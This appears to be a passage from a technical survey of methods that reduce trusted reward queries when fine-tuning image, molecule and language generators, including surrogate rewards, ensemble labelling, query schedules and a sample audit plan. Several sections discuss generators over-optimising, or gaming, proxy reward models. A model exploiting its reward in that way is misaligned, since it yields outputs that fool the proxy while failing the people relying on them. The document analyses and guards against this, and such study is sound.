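Querying in rounds without the bonus and the β penalty did worse on all three tasks than fitting a surrogate once to a single batch from the pretrained model, though only slightly worse on proteins. The comparison removes both safeguards together, so it can't show which one matters. It also doesn't show how many queries SEIKO saves, because no other method ran long enough to match its results.

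### SQDF: better images from the same queries

SEIKO trains the generator by backpropagating the surrogate's gradient through a chain of denoising steps. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps SEIKO's rounds and surrogates but backpropagates through only one denoising step at a time. Its method, SQDF, takes a partly denoised image from a store of earlier samples and has the generator denoise it by one step. A consistency model, which turns a noisy image into a finished one in a single jump, then predicts the finished image. The surrogate scores that prediction, and its gradient is used to adjust the single denoising step, subject to a KL penalty.

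Predictions from very noisy images are unreliable, so SQDF multiplies the score by 0.9 once for each remaining denoising step. With 49 steps left, the score gets only 0.6% of its full weight.

Kang and colleagues tested SQDF on SEIKO's image task, with the same 15,360 queries in four rounds. They also measured how varied the images were and how well they matched their prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Variety (DreamSim distance) |
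|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SQDF's lead in aesthetic score over the better version of SEIKO is within the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that SQDF saves queries. The differences in the other columns are very large. SEIKO's images scored well but mostly no longer showed the animal in the prompt, so SEIKO over-optimised despite its bonus and KL penalties.

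However, the penalties weren't equally strong. SQDF ran with a KL weight of 1 and SEIKO with 0.01, the value in its published code. Kang and colleagues varied the penalty for two other training methods, and SQDF mostly kept its advantage, but they didn't vary it for SEIKO. A stronger penalty for SEIKO might have narrowed the gap.

The test was also easy for the surrogates because both they and the trusted reward used CLIP. The trusted reward was an aesthetic predictor that works from CLIP's numerical description of an image, and the surrogate was a small network on top of a CLIP encoder. A person's taste may depend on details that CLIP leaves out, and such a surrogate could not learn those details however many queries it was trained on.

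### SEGO: one query at a time

SEIKO scores hundreds or thousands of outputs before it refits the surrogate. Kopf, Nevado and Schwaller (2026), in *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design*, refit after every single query. Their method, SEGO, combines the molecule generator Saturn with a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives each prediction its own margin of error. After a small starting batch, it repeats these steps:

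1. Copy the main generator, which trains only on true scores.
2. Train the copy on the surrogate's predicted scores, typically for 20 updates.
3. Sample a library of candidates from the copy, then delete the copy.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest expected improvement.
5. Query the trusted reward for that one molecule.
6. Use the answer to refit the surrogate and update the main generator.

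SEGO guards against surrogate errors mainly by deleting the copy, so a bad surrogate can waste a query but can't permanently affect the main generator.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a molecule would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best score is 0.70. A molecule with a predicted score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.004. A second molecule, with a predicted score of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10, has an expected improvement of 0.020, so SEGO would test the second molecule even though its predicted score is lower.

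Kopf and colleagues first tried SEGO on the artificial task of finding small ringed molecules with a very large polar surface, using at most 100 queries. SEGO found 63 molecules above the target score on average. Saturn alone found none, since 100 queries allowed only six updates. A surrogate choosing from 500 random known molecules found almost none, because hardly any of the 500 scored above the target.

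Starting the copy from the main generator was essential. When it started from the pretrained model instead, only three of ten runs found any hits. It is less clear whether training the copy on the surrogate helps. More updates gave better results on average, but most differences between 20 updates and none were not statistically significant.

SEGO also tended to propose similar molecules. In one version, 59 hits shared only 12 chemical formulas because the search kept rearranging the same atoms. Requiring candidates to beat the best score by a margin of 0.05 or 0.1 gave significantly more formulas without reducing the number of hits. Near-copies of the best molecule seldom clear this margin because their predicted scores are close to its score and have little uncertainty.

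SEGO came within 5% of the best score on PMO, the molecular benchmark of Gao and colleagues, using 100 queries where other methods used 1,000. This is a strong result, but it is state of the art only on a favourable comparison. PMO adds up scores over 23 tasks and rewards early success, and its usual measure is the average of the ten best molecules. On that measure SEGO scored 11.16, behind four of the seven other methods, the best of which scored 11.71. SEGO leads only when its single best molecule, at 11.86, is compared with the others' ten-molecule averages. Kopf and colleagues base their claim of state-of-the-art performance on this comparison, arguing that one molecule in 100 is the same share as ten in 1,000. But the best molecule always scores at least as high as the average of the best ten.

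The docking test is better evidence of query savings. It counts the queries each method needed to find ten molecules with good docking scores that were also drug-like and easy to make. GEAM assembles molecules from fragments.

| Target protein | GEAM | Saturn | SEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARP1 | 743 | 518 | 133 |
| FA7 | 1,446 | 924 | 244 |
| 5HT1B | 531 | 105 | 53 |
| BRAF | 892 | 581 | 208 |
| JAK2 | 537 | 348 | 90 |

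SEGO needed between a quarter and a half of Saturn's queries. One of its ten runs on FA7 didn't find ten molecules within the limit of 600 queries, so the FA7 average slightly understates the queries needed. The number of queries also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 127 on PARP1.

### Labelling the prompts on which reward models disagree

In RLHF, a developer can save labels by asking only about comparisons that a reward model can't already predict. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, make this choice prompt by prompt with an ensemble of reward models:

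1. The generator writes 20 responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Each reward model votes for the response it scores highest.
3. The algorithm measures how divided the votes are by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of votes for each response.
4. For prompts with divided votes, the trusted reward compares two responses. For the rest, the ensemble's average prediction decides which response is better.
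5. The generator trains on both sets of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The reward models train only on the trusted labels.

With ten reward models, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, an even split between two responses has 0.69, and a split of five, three and two has 1.03. AERO sets a new cutoff for each batch, at the point that best separates high entropies from low ones. The cutoff needs no tuning, but it is relative, so the ensemble still labels some prompts in a batch even if it is uncertain about all of them.

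AERO also chooses which two responses to compare. For a trusted label, it takes the response that a randomly chosen reward model scores highest. It pairs this with the response whose score relative to the first varies most across the ensemble. For labels the ensemble provides itself, AERO takes the pair for which the ensemble's prediction is most certain. In both cases it skips near-ties, where even a perfect labeller would have little basis for choosing.

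Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with ordinary online DPO, which gets a trusted label for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also lets an ensemble supply some labels. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an outside model judges the answers, with the number of trusted labels in brackets.

| Generator | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
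| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 51–57% fewer trusted labels than online DPO and 30–40% fewer than SEA. Its win rates were clearly higher than SEA's only for the Qwen model. In a control run, Singhal and colleagues picked the same share of prompts at random to send to the trusted reward. The average win rate was lower at every budget, so the choice of prompts mattered as well as their number.

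Like other ensemble methods, AERO can't detect mistakes that all its reward models share, so it would use the wrong label without querying the trusted reward. Sending the trusted reward a small random share of the prompts on which the models all agree would be a sensible check and would give a running estimate of how often the ensemble's labels are wrong.

### Choosing which problems need a reference answer

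In RLVR, the reference answer is often the expensive part. If nobody has written one, the generator's own most common answer can be used instead at no cost. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that using these majority answers helps at first, but training then collapses because wrong majority answers reinforce themselves. Masking the wrong ones kept training stable, so they asked which problems should get reference answers when the budget covers only 20% of them.

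Their measure of a label's value is the distance between the advantages it would produce and those from the majority answer:

$$s=\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(A_g-\tilde A_g\big)^2}$$

where A_g is output g's advantage under the true answer and Ã_g its advantage under the majority answer. Suppose that five of eight outputs answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. If 12 is right, the distance is 0 and a label would change nothing. If 15 is right, the majority label gives the two right outputs −1.29 instead of +1.73, and the distance is 5.3. If none of the three answers is right, true labels would give no signal at all, and the distance is 2.8. The most valuable labels therefore go to problems where a sizeable minority is right.

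Computing this distance requires the true answer, so the practical method, CARE, relies on two small classifiers instead. Their inputs include the spread of answers, the lengths of the outputs and the generator's internal activations. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority labels most likely to be right and gives less weight to the less certain ones. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates the distance. CARE requests the true answers for the highest-ranked problems and drops the rest from training. It also trains the classifiers on each answer it obtains.

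The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, where answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, chosen by the real distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
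| 100% true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE came within about one point of full labelling for two models and four points for the third. Picking the problems with the most varied answers, a rule similar to AERO's, was no better than picking at random.

It is less clear how much of CARE's lead comes from choosing well which problems to label. The other methods that labelled 20% of problems still trained on majority answers for the remaining 80%, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped the doubtful cases. This is presumably why CARE beat even a method that knew the real distances. When Wang and colleagues removed the majority-labelled problems from the other methods, all of them improved, and CARE then beat most but not all of them. Training on the labelled problems alone is therefore a good first step for a developer with a small labelling budget.

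One reference answer can grade every output for its problem on every pass, whereas one docking run scores only one molecule.

### Screening molecules before the query

A molecule generator can propose far more candidates than the query budget allows. The "graph memory" of Yang and colleagues is a small neural network that predicts a molecule's score from its graph. It ranks each batch of proposals and sends only some of them to the trusted reward: one molecule in 16 for the fragment-based generator GenMol, and half for REINVENT and a genetic algorithm. Selection is random for the first 50 or 100 queries, and after that the network keeps learning from true scores.

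Yang and colleagues tested it on 22 of the PMO tasks. The table gives the average score of the ten best molecules, without and with the graph memory.

| Generator | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GenMol | 0.542 → 0.613 | 0.648 → 0.784 |
| InVirtuoGen (a flow model) | 0.532 → 0.569 | 0.687 → 0.730 |
| REINVENT | 0.531 → 0.571 | 0.780 → 0.762 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.530 → 0.557 | 0.753 → 0.733 |

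The extra ranking improved all four generators at 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, REINVENT and the genetic algorithm had learned enough from their own scores that they no longer needed it. GenMol's gain is somewhat inflated because the experiment started it from unranked fragments, a harder start than in its published setup.

Graph memory has no uncertainty bonus, so it tends to concentrate on whatever has already scored well. On one task, the variety of GenMol's 100 best molecules fell from 0.81 to 0.30. The problem was worse with REINVENT, because it also trains on the selected molecules. When the network always selected its top-ranked half, three of six runs stalled, one of them after 600 queries, with the generator repeatedly proposing molecules it had already tested.

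Random selection weighted towards high predictions stopped the stalling. The weighting was mild: at the setting used, a molecule with a predicted score of 0.9 has about 2.2 times the weight of one predicted at 0.1. Querying only half of each batch also gives REINVENT twice as many updates for the same number of queries. Those extra updates may explain much of its gain at 1,000 queries, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of better selection.

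### Reusing scores that are already paid for

Because of clipping, GRPO and PPO can reuse a scored batch for only a few updates. Saturn avoids this limit with a different training objective. For each molecule x, it minimises

$$\big(\log \pi_{\text{prior}}(x)+\sigma R(x)-\log\pi(x)\big)^2$$

where π_prior is the pretrained generator, π the current one, R the reward and σ a constant. The first two terms set a target for the molecule's log-probability. The target is the same whichever version of the generator proposed the molecule, so old scores remain usable.

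Saturn keeps its 100 best molecules and trains on them again after every batch, typically ten times. Each time it writes them as different SMILES strings, since one molecule can be written in many valid ways (CCO and OCC are both ethanol). This gives the generator several training examples from each reward query.

SEGO uses the same technique on its surrogate. When Kopf and colleagues gave the surrogate five spellings of each scored molecule instead of one, the average number of hits in 100 queries rose from 33 to 65. Ten or 20 spellings brought no significant further gain. They also tested replay as a replacement for the surrogate-trained copy. With 210 rounds of replay per query, the main generator found fewer hits, and fewer of its runs found any.

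Yang and colleagues compared replay with selection on GenMol. Over 10,000 queries, replay raised the average score from 0.648 to 0.744, while graph memory reached 0.784 and did best on 16 of 22 tasks. GenMol's weights stay fixed during the search, so "replay" here meant building new molecules around the best old ones, not retraining the model. We can therefore infer little from this result about replay in a generator that learns.

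Replay is riskier when the reward has random errors. If 10,000 molecules are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the 100 highest scores will be about 0.27 too high on average. A store of top scorers would consist of molecules with lucky measurements, and training would reuse them many times. Remeasuring the stored molecules would take only 100 extra queries and remove most of this bias, if the new measurements replace the old ones.

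### Saved queries and added computation

Methods that save reward queries usually generate more samples. If AERO used the same 128 prompts per round as online DPO, its 500 rounds produced 1.28 million responses, or about 40 for each trusted label in the Qwen run. Online DPO generates two per label. With graph memory, GenMol proposes 160,000 molecules for 10,000 queries. SQDF's updates took 490 seconds each on two graphics processors, or about 11 hours over four rounds of 20 updates.

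Other techniques save generation or training time without reducing the number of queries. SQDF stores half-finished images so the generator can learn from old samples, but the surrogate scores them, so they don't replace any trusted queries. In another of Kang and colleagues' tests, removing the store raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and slightly reduced variety. CARE saves labels and also saves training time, because dropping doubtful problems shortens each step by 21%. For a reward that takes milliseconds, the extra generation in AERO or graph memory would take longer than the queries it saves.

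None of these experiments requested a new laboratory measurement or a human judgment.

| Method | What served as the trusted reward | What limits the surrogate's errors |
|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | Predictors of fluorescence, drug-likeness and aesthetic quality | New queries each round, two KL penalties |
| SQDF | An aesthetic predictor | The same rounds of queries, a stronger KL penalty |
| SEGO | Benchmark formulas and predictors, fast docking | A refit after each query, deletion of the surrogate-trained copy |
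| AERO | A reward model that always gives the same answer | Trusted labels where the ensemble disagrees |
| CARE | Answers already in a dataset | Less weight on uncertain labels, removal of doubtful problems |
| Graph memory | Benchmark formulas and predictors | Regular training on true scores, random selection for REINVENT |

Simulated rewards let researchers repeat a run ten times, which few laboratories could afford with real ones, but they omit some of the difficulties of real rewards. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model doesn't reproduce the inconsistency of human feedback. People often disagree about the same comparisons that an ensemble's models disagree about, so AERO might spend much of a human labelling budget on its least reliable labels. Simulations also return results immediately. If a laboratory returns results once a week, SEGO's 100 single-molecule queries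 would take nearly two years, while a method that sends all 100 molecules together would need one week.

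## Choosing how often to query the reward

A developer with a fixed number of reward queries still has to decide when to spend them. "Query frequency" can mean any of four choices:

- **The interval between rounds** is the amount of training between one batch of queries and the next.
- **The size of a round** is the number of outputs in each batch.
- **The number of repeats** is how many times the developer queries the reward about the same output.
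- **The interval within an episode** applies when a single output unfolds over many steps, such as a robot's attempt to open a drawer. The developer can score the robot's progress after every action or only after every tenth.

The same 10,000 queries could cover ten rounds of 1,000 outputs, a hundred rounds of 100, or ten rounds of 500 with each output scored twice.

With long intervals between queries, the generator trains on outdated scores because the surrogate has learned from outputs that the generator no longer produces. Short intervals keep the surrogate current, but sending out the outputs, waiting for the answers and refitting the surrogate add a fixed amount of time and money to each round, on top of the price of its queries. If a round takes two days and costs 200 dollars to organise, splitting 10,000 queries into ten rounds adds 20 days and 2,000 dollars, while splitting them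 into rounds of 64 adds 314 days and 31,400 dollars.

This trade-off matters when the developer uses a learned reward in place of the trusted one between rounds of queries. It disappears when a program can compute the trusted score in milliseconds, because the developer can then score every output at every update.

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* that a learned reward can go out of date suddenly. They fitted a reward model to the behaviour of an agent acting at random, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply at step 1,000, when a trained agent replaced the random one. They therefore refitted the reward model every 400 steps in simple control tasks. For traffic lights, they started with intervals of about 100 steps and lengthened them by a factor of 1.3 each time. Lengthening the intervals makes sense if the agent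 changes fastest early in training, but the researchers didn't compare fixed and lengthening intervals.

### Offline, periodic and continuous querying

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules for RLHF at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. Each query returned a preference between two responses to a prompt.

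A simulator made the choices. It was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave the two responses scores R₁ and R₂, then chose the first with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The simulator's choices were therefore partly random, as human choices are. For example, when the scores of two responses differed by 0.4, it picked the worse response 40% of the time.

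| Method | Where the responses come from | Rounds in 200,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | 1 |
| Periodic | The model trained in the previous round | About 8, with 25,600 choices in each |
| Online | The latest model | 3,125, with 64 choices in each |
| Online with exploration | The latest model, using the pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 3,125, with 64 choices in each |

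After every 400 batches, the periodic method fits a new reward model to all the choices so far, then retrains the generator from its starting point. This takes a lot of compute when rounds are frequent. Over eight equal rounds, the reward models train on 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rounds' worth of choices, 4.5 times as many as in a single fit at the end. Over 3,125 rounds, the ratio would exceed 1,500.

The online method avoids this by slightly updating the existing reward model and generator after every batch. For each of 64 prompts, the generator writes 16 responses, and the simulator compares two of them picked at random. After updating the reward model, the method trains the generator on the queried pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted scores, using each pair in both orders. It then trains the generator the same way on 64 more prompts without any queries. In total, the method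 uses 64 simulator choices to train the generator on 512 ordered pairs.

This result depends on the reward model. When Asghari and colleagues trained the generator directly on the choices, it did somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than the online one.

The exploration method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, which increase its size by less than 5%. Each network predicts which response in a pair will win. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the method queries the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

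The online method with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's result with 200,000. This reduction of more than 90% comes from frequent updates and exploration together. The periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one, so newer responses account for part of the gain, and exploration improved further on ordinary online training. Asghari and colleagues plot all four learning curves but don't report how much each change reduced the number of choices needed, so a developer who adopts only the frequent updates shouldn't expect a tenfold reduction.

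Even the comparison between periodic and online training changes more than the interval. The online method also updates its models differently, trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and adds a small term to the training signal. Asghari and colleagues say that periodic training improves as the interval shrinks, but their experiments use only the 400-batch interval.

The simulator also scored the final models, so a model that learned any flaw in the simulator's preferences would have appeared to improve. The simulator answered instantly, but if human raters took an hour to judge each batch of 64, the 20,000 choices would take 13 days of continuous work, and the generator would have to wait for each batch.

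### Why online training can suddenly decline

Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues could limit this decline by returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate, but both fixes gave worse results than changing the training signal.

Let p be the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response beats the other one in its pair. The usual signal for that response is p − ½. If p is 0.7, the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. The new signal is

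$$p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number that they call an "affirmative nudge". With ε at 0.05, chosen here only for illustration, the two signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Training still favours the better response, but it now encourages the pair as a whole. With this change, training no longer collapsed, and the learning rate could stay high.

The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works, but its sampling method suggests a reason. At each step, the generator picks only from its five most likely tokens. When training discourages a bad response, some of the probability can move to tokens outside the top five, which are never sampled and so never scored. Performance would seem normal until one of these tokens entered the top five, which could make the decline sudden. The nudge moves probability back to the sampled tokens.

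If the generator sampled from its full distribution, shifting every signal by the same constant would make no difference on average. The nudge may therefore help less in methods that sample from all tokens.

The KL penalty in these runs gives only limited protection against slow drift, because its reference is a moving average of the generator's recent weights and drifts too.

### The projected 1,000-fold saving

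Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need 1 million choices to match offline training on 1 billion. This 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate against the starting model with the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment.

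Small errors in b greatly change the estimated saving at 1 million choices. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at 1 million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold.

The curve is also based on the assumption that both methods would eventually win every comparison with enough data. A model with 9 billion parameters may reach its limit well before that, so the tenfold saving is much better evidence for planning a run than the projection is.

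### What to carry over between rounds

Most developers can't update after every 64 answers, so they alternate between collecting labels and training for longer periods. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests what to keep from one round to the next.

They trained a generator with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers to produce preferences. This reward model served as the trusted reward. They then fitted a proxy with 70 million or 160 million parameters and trained the generator on it for 6,000 steps with a very light KL penalty.

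| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | The latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | The latest model, an average of all models' scores, the lowest score, or a model with averaged weights | Combining small models brought little benefit, but combining larger ones helped |
| Generator | The original model, the latest one, or a blend | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

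Repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the trusted score turned negative once the generator's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score was still positive at that divergence for all three ways of combining the labels.

Runs that continued from the latest generator over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Their average trusted score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the latest generator with its own starting point gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most still didn't recover.

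This seems to conflict with Asghari and colleagues' success in updating one generator continuously, but the interval between updates probably explains the difference. Wolf and colleagues trained for thousands of steps before collecting new labels, which gave the generator time to exploit each reward model thoroughly. With only 64 choices between updates, the reward model can correct mistakes sooner. It seems safest to restart the generator after long intervals and to continue from the latest one only when intervals are short.

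For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Three is not necessarily the right number for every project. The reward model had 1,000 labelled pairs in the first round and up to 4,000 in the fourth, so part of the gain may come from having more labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which makes this more plausible.

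Wolf and colleagues found support for keeping old labels and restarting the generator. However, they didn't test a single round of 4,000 labels, so their results can't show how much a developer gains by dividing a fixed budget into rounds.

### Direct tests of the interval

Two other experiments varied only an interval in the training method. Both favoured an interval of 10, though for different kinds of step.

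In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot with rewards from vision-language models, which interpret images and text. They queried the reward every 5, 10 or 16 environment steps and reused the latest score between queries.

Three kinds of reward were tested. One estimated how much of the task the robot had finished, another indicated only whether it had finished, and the third indicated whether it was closer to its goal than in an earlier image. Before reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 55.6% of attempts.

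| Reward | Every 5 steps | Every 10 steps | Every 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 57.8% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Completion | 55.5% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Comparison with an earlier image | 57.1% | 56.6% | 52.6% |

Ten steps gave the best result for two rewards and nearly the best for the third. But most of the differences are too small to be meaningful, since success rates had a standard deviation of up to 3.7 points when Wu and colleagues re-evaluated the same trained robot. The only clear difference is the drop to 52.6%, though each setting was trained only once.

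The drop makes sense because a comparison describes a recent change in the robot's position, so it goes out of date quickly. After 16 steps, the robot may have dropped the object that earned it a good score. An estimate of overall progress usually changes more slowly. At the other extreme, querying every 5 steps often means scoring almost the same scene twice.

Querying every 10 steps instead of every 5 also halves the number of queries. Training took about 768,000 environment steps, so the longer interval needed 76,800 queries instead of 153,600. A progress query took 0.36 seconds, so 76,800 of them would take 7.7 hours if run one after another. A comparison query took 7.1 seconds because the model first wrote out its reasoning, so the same number would take over six days.

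Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of interval in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*. They based their reward on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Because FID can't score one image at a time, they kept a reference set of 5,000 generated images, replaced 50 of them with new ones, and used the resulting FID to score those 50 together.

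The reference set becomes outdated as the generator improves, so new images might receive a high reward for correcting a fault that the current generator no longer has. Li and colleagues compared regenerating the whole set every 5, 10 and 20 training steps, and got the lowest final FID with 10. At that interval, regeneration added about 4.6% to the training time, so doing it every 5 steps would add about 9%.

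Outdated images could explain why replacing the set every 10 steps worked better than every 20, but not why it worked better than every 5. Replacing the set too often may make the reward less steady, or the difference between 5 and 10 may be due to chance.

These tests don't establish 10 as a general rule, because each tried only three intervals on one type of task. The intervals also aren't equivalent, since the robot didn't learn during its ten steps, while the image generator was updated ten times. A higher learning rate would change the generator more in those ten updates and might require a shorter interval. A better guide is how much the generator has changed since the last round, measured by KL divergence or by the surrogate's accuracy on new outputs.

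### How many times to score the same output

If a reward has random error, the developer can score each output several times or score more outputs once each. The best choice depends on how noisy the reward is and how expensive it is to generate an output compared with scoring one.

Let σ²ₙ be the variance of repeated scores for one output, and σ²ₒ the variance of true scores between outputs. Generating an output costs c_g, and one query costs c_q. With a total budget of C and k queries per output, the developer can afford C/(c_g + kc_q) outputs. The variance of their average score is

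$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_o^2+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{k}\right)(c_g+k c_q)$$

The average score stands in here for the training update, which also averages over outputs. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k:

$$\sigma_o^2 c_q\,k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_n^2 c_g}{k}$$

The first grows with k because repeats use up money that could pay for new outputs. The second shrinks because repeats reduce noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

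$$k=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_n^2\,c_g}{\sigma_o^2\,c_q}}$$

Suppose the two variances are equal, an output costs one cent to generate, and a query costs one dollar. The formula gives k = 0.1. Since k can't be less than one, the developer should query each output once. A budget of 1,000 dollars then pays for 990 outputs. If the developer queried each output twice, the same budget would pay for only 497, and the variance of the average would be about 50% higher.

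Repeated queries make more sense when generating a sample costs more than scoring it. If a video costs 50 cents to generate, a judge's score costs one cent, and the noise variance is half the variance between videos, the formula gives k = 5. Two queries are better than one whenever the formula gives a value above √2, or about 1.4.

The term c_g should include training on the output as well as generating it. In Li and colleagues' timing test, generating images took 22.7 seconds per step and training on them took 157.3. Counting both makes c_g about eight times as large and k almost three times as large.

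For GRPO, σ²ₒ should be the variance between answers to the same prompt, which can be much smaller than the variance across all prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If true scores within a group had a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance ratio would be 9, and k would be 3 if a query cost as much as generating and training on an output. If a query cost ten times as much, k would fall to 0.95, so one query would again be best.

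The same reasoning usually applies to human choices. If a rater picks the better response 60% of the time, a single choice is wrong 40% of the time. The majority vote of three independent choices is still wrong 35% of the time and costs three times as much. Asghari and colleagues asked for one choice per pair, but they didn't test asking for several.

The formula can give bad advice in several situations:

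- **The developer needs to identify the best output.** The leading candidates need a second measurement, because high scores are often lucky ones.
- **Training reuses a score many times.** Outputs in a replay store deserve more repeats than outputs that the generator trains on once.
- **Repeated scores share an error.** Only the part of the error that changes between queries belongs in σ²ₙ.
- **New outputs are scarce.** A developer with only 200 prompts from real users can't keep adding new prompts to average out the noise.
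- **The algorithm enlarges small differences.** With standard GRPO, the variance of the average score understates the harm that noise does in near-ties.

### A worked plan for 10,000 queries

The following plan is an illustration, and none of the experiments above tested these exact proportions. Suppose an expert charges one dollar to judge whether a language model's answer is right and returns results within two days. A reward model scores the answers during training, and the expert's judgments serve as the trusted reward.

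| Purpose | Queries |
|---|---|
| First round, using answers from the untrained generator | 2,000 |
| Nine later rounds of 700 answers | 6,300 |
| Ten audits of 100 randomly chosen answers | 1,000 |
| Reserve | 700 |

The first round is large because the reward model needs enough labels to be useful before the generator starts training on it. The figure of 2,000 comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with comparisons, so a task with simpler judgments might need fewer. If the reward model predicts held-out labels well after 1,000 answers, the developer can save the other 1,000 for later.

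The generator then trains for 50 updates before each audit, or 500 in total. At 1,024 answers per update, the reward model scores 512,000 answers, about 51 for every query to the expert.

Each audit follows the procedure described earlier, using fresh answers from the current generator. The developer can send the audit answers to the expert with the next round, so the whole plan involves 11 two-day waits. After each audit, the developer can add its labels to the training data for the next reward model. The final audit should stay separate because it measures the finished generator.

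In the later rounds, about 400 of the 700 queries could go to answers that several reward models score differently, and the other 300 to answers with the highest predicted scores, where exploitation is most likely to show. The developer scores each answer once, keeps all the old labels, and saves the generator before every round. Because the intervals are short, training can continue from the latest generator as long as the audits show no decline.

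An audit of 100 answers can detect only fairly large changes. If the reward model agrees with the expert on 85% of answers in one audit, a fall of about 11 points in the next is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller falls need confirmation from another audit or from some of the reserve.

| Sign | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert falls by 11 points or more | Halve the interval to 25 updates |
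| The reward model's average score rises while the expert's falls | Stop, return to the last good checkpoint and use the reserve to label high-scoring answers |
| Answers suddenly change in length, format or language | Start the next round early |
| The reward model predicts new labels as accurately as old ones in two rounds running | Extend the interval to 65 updates, or halve the next round |
| The expert's scores stop improving over three audits, although the reward model remains accurate | Stop training and keep the remaining queries |

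Halving the interval between query rounds without adding queries also halves the size of each round. If the smaller rounds no longer improve the reward model, the developer should add queries from the reserve or plan fewer updates.

Longer delays favour fewer and larger rounds. If the expert took a month to return each batch, this plan would take 11 months, while four larger rounds and a final audit would take about five. But the generator would train longer between labels, so it would need a stronger KL penalty or a restart from the original model after each round.
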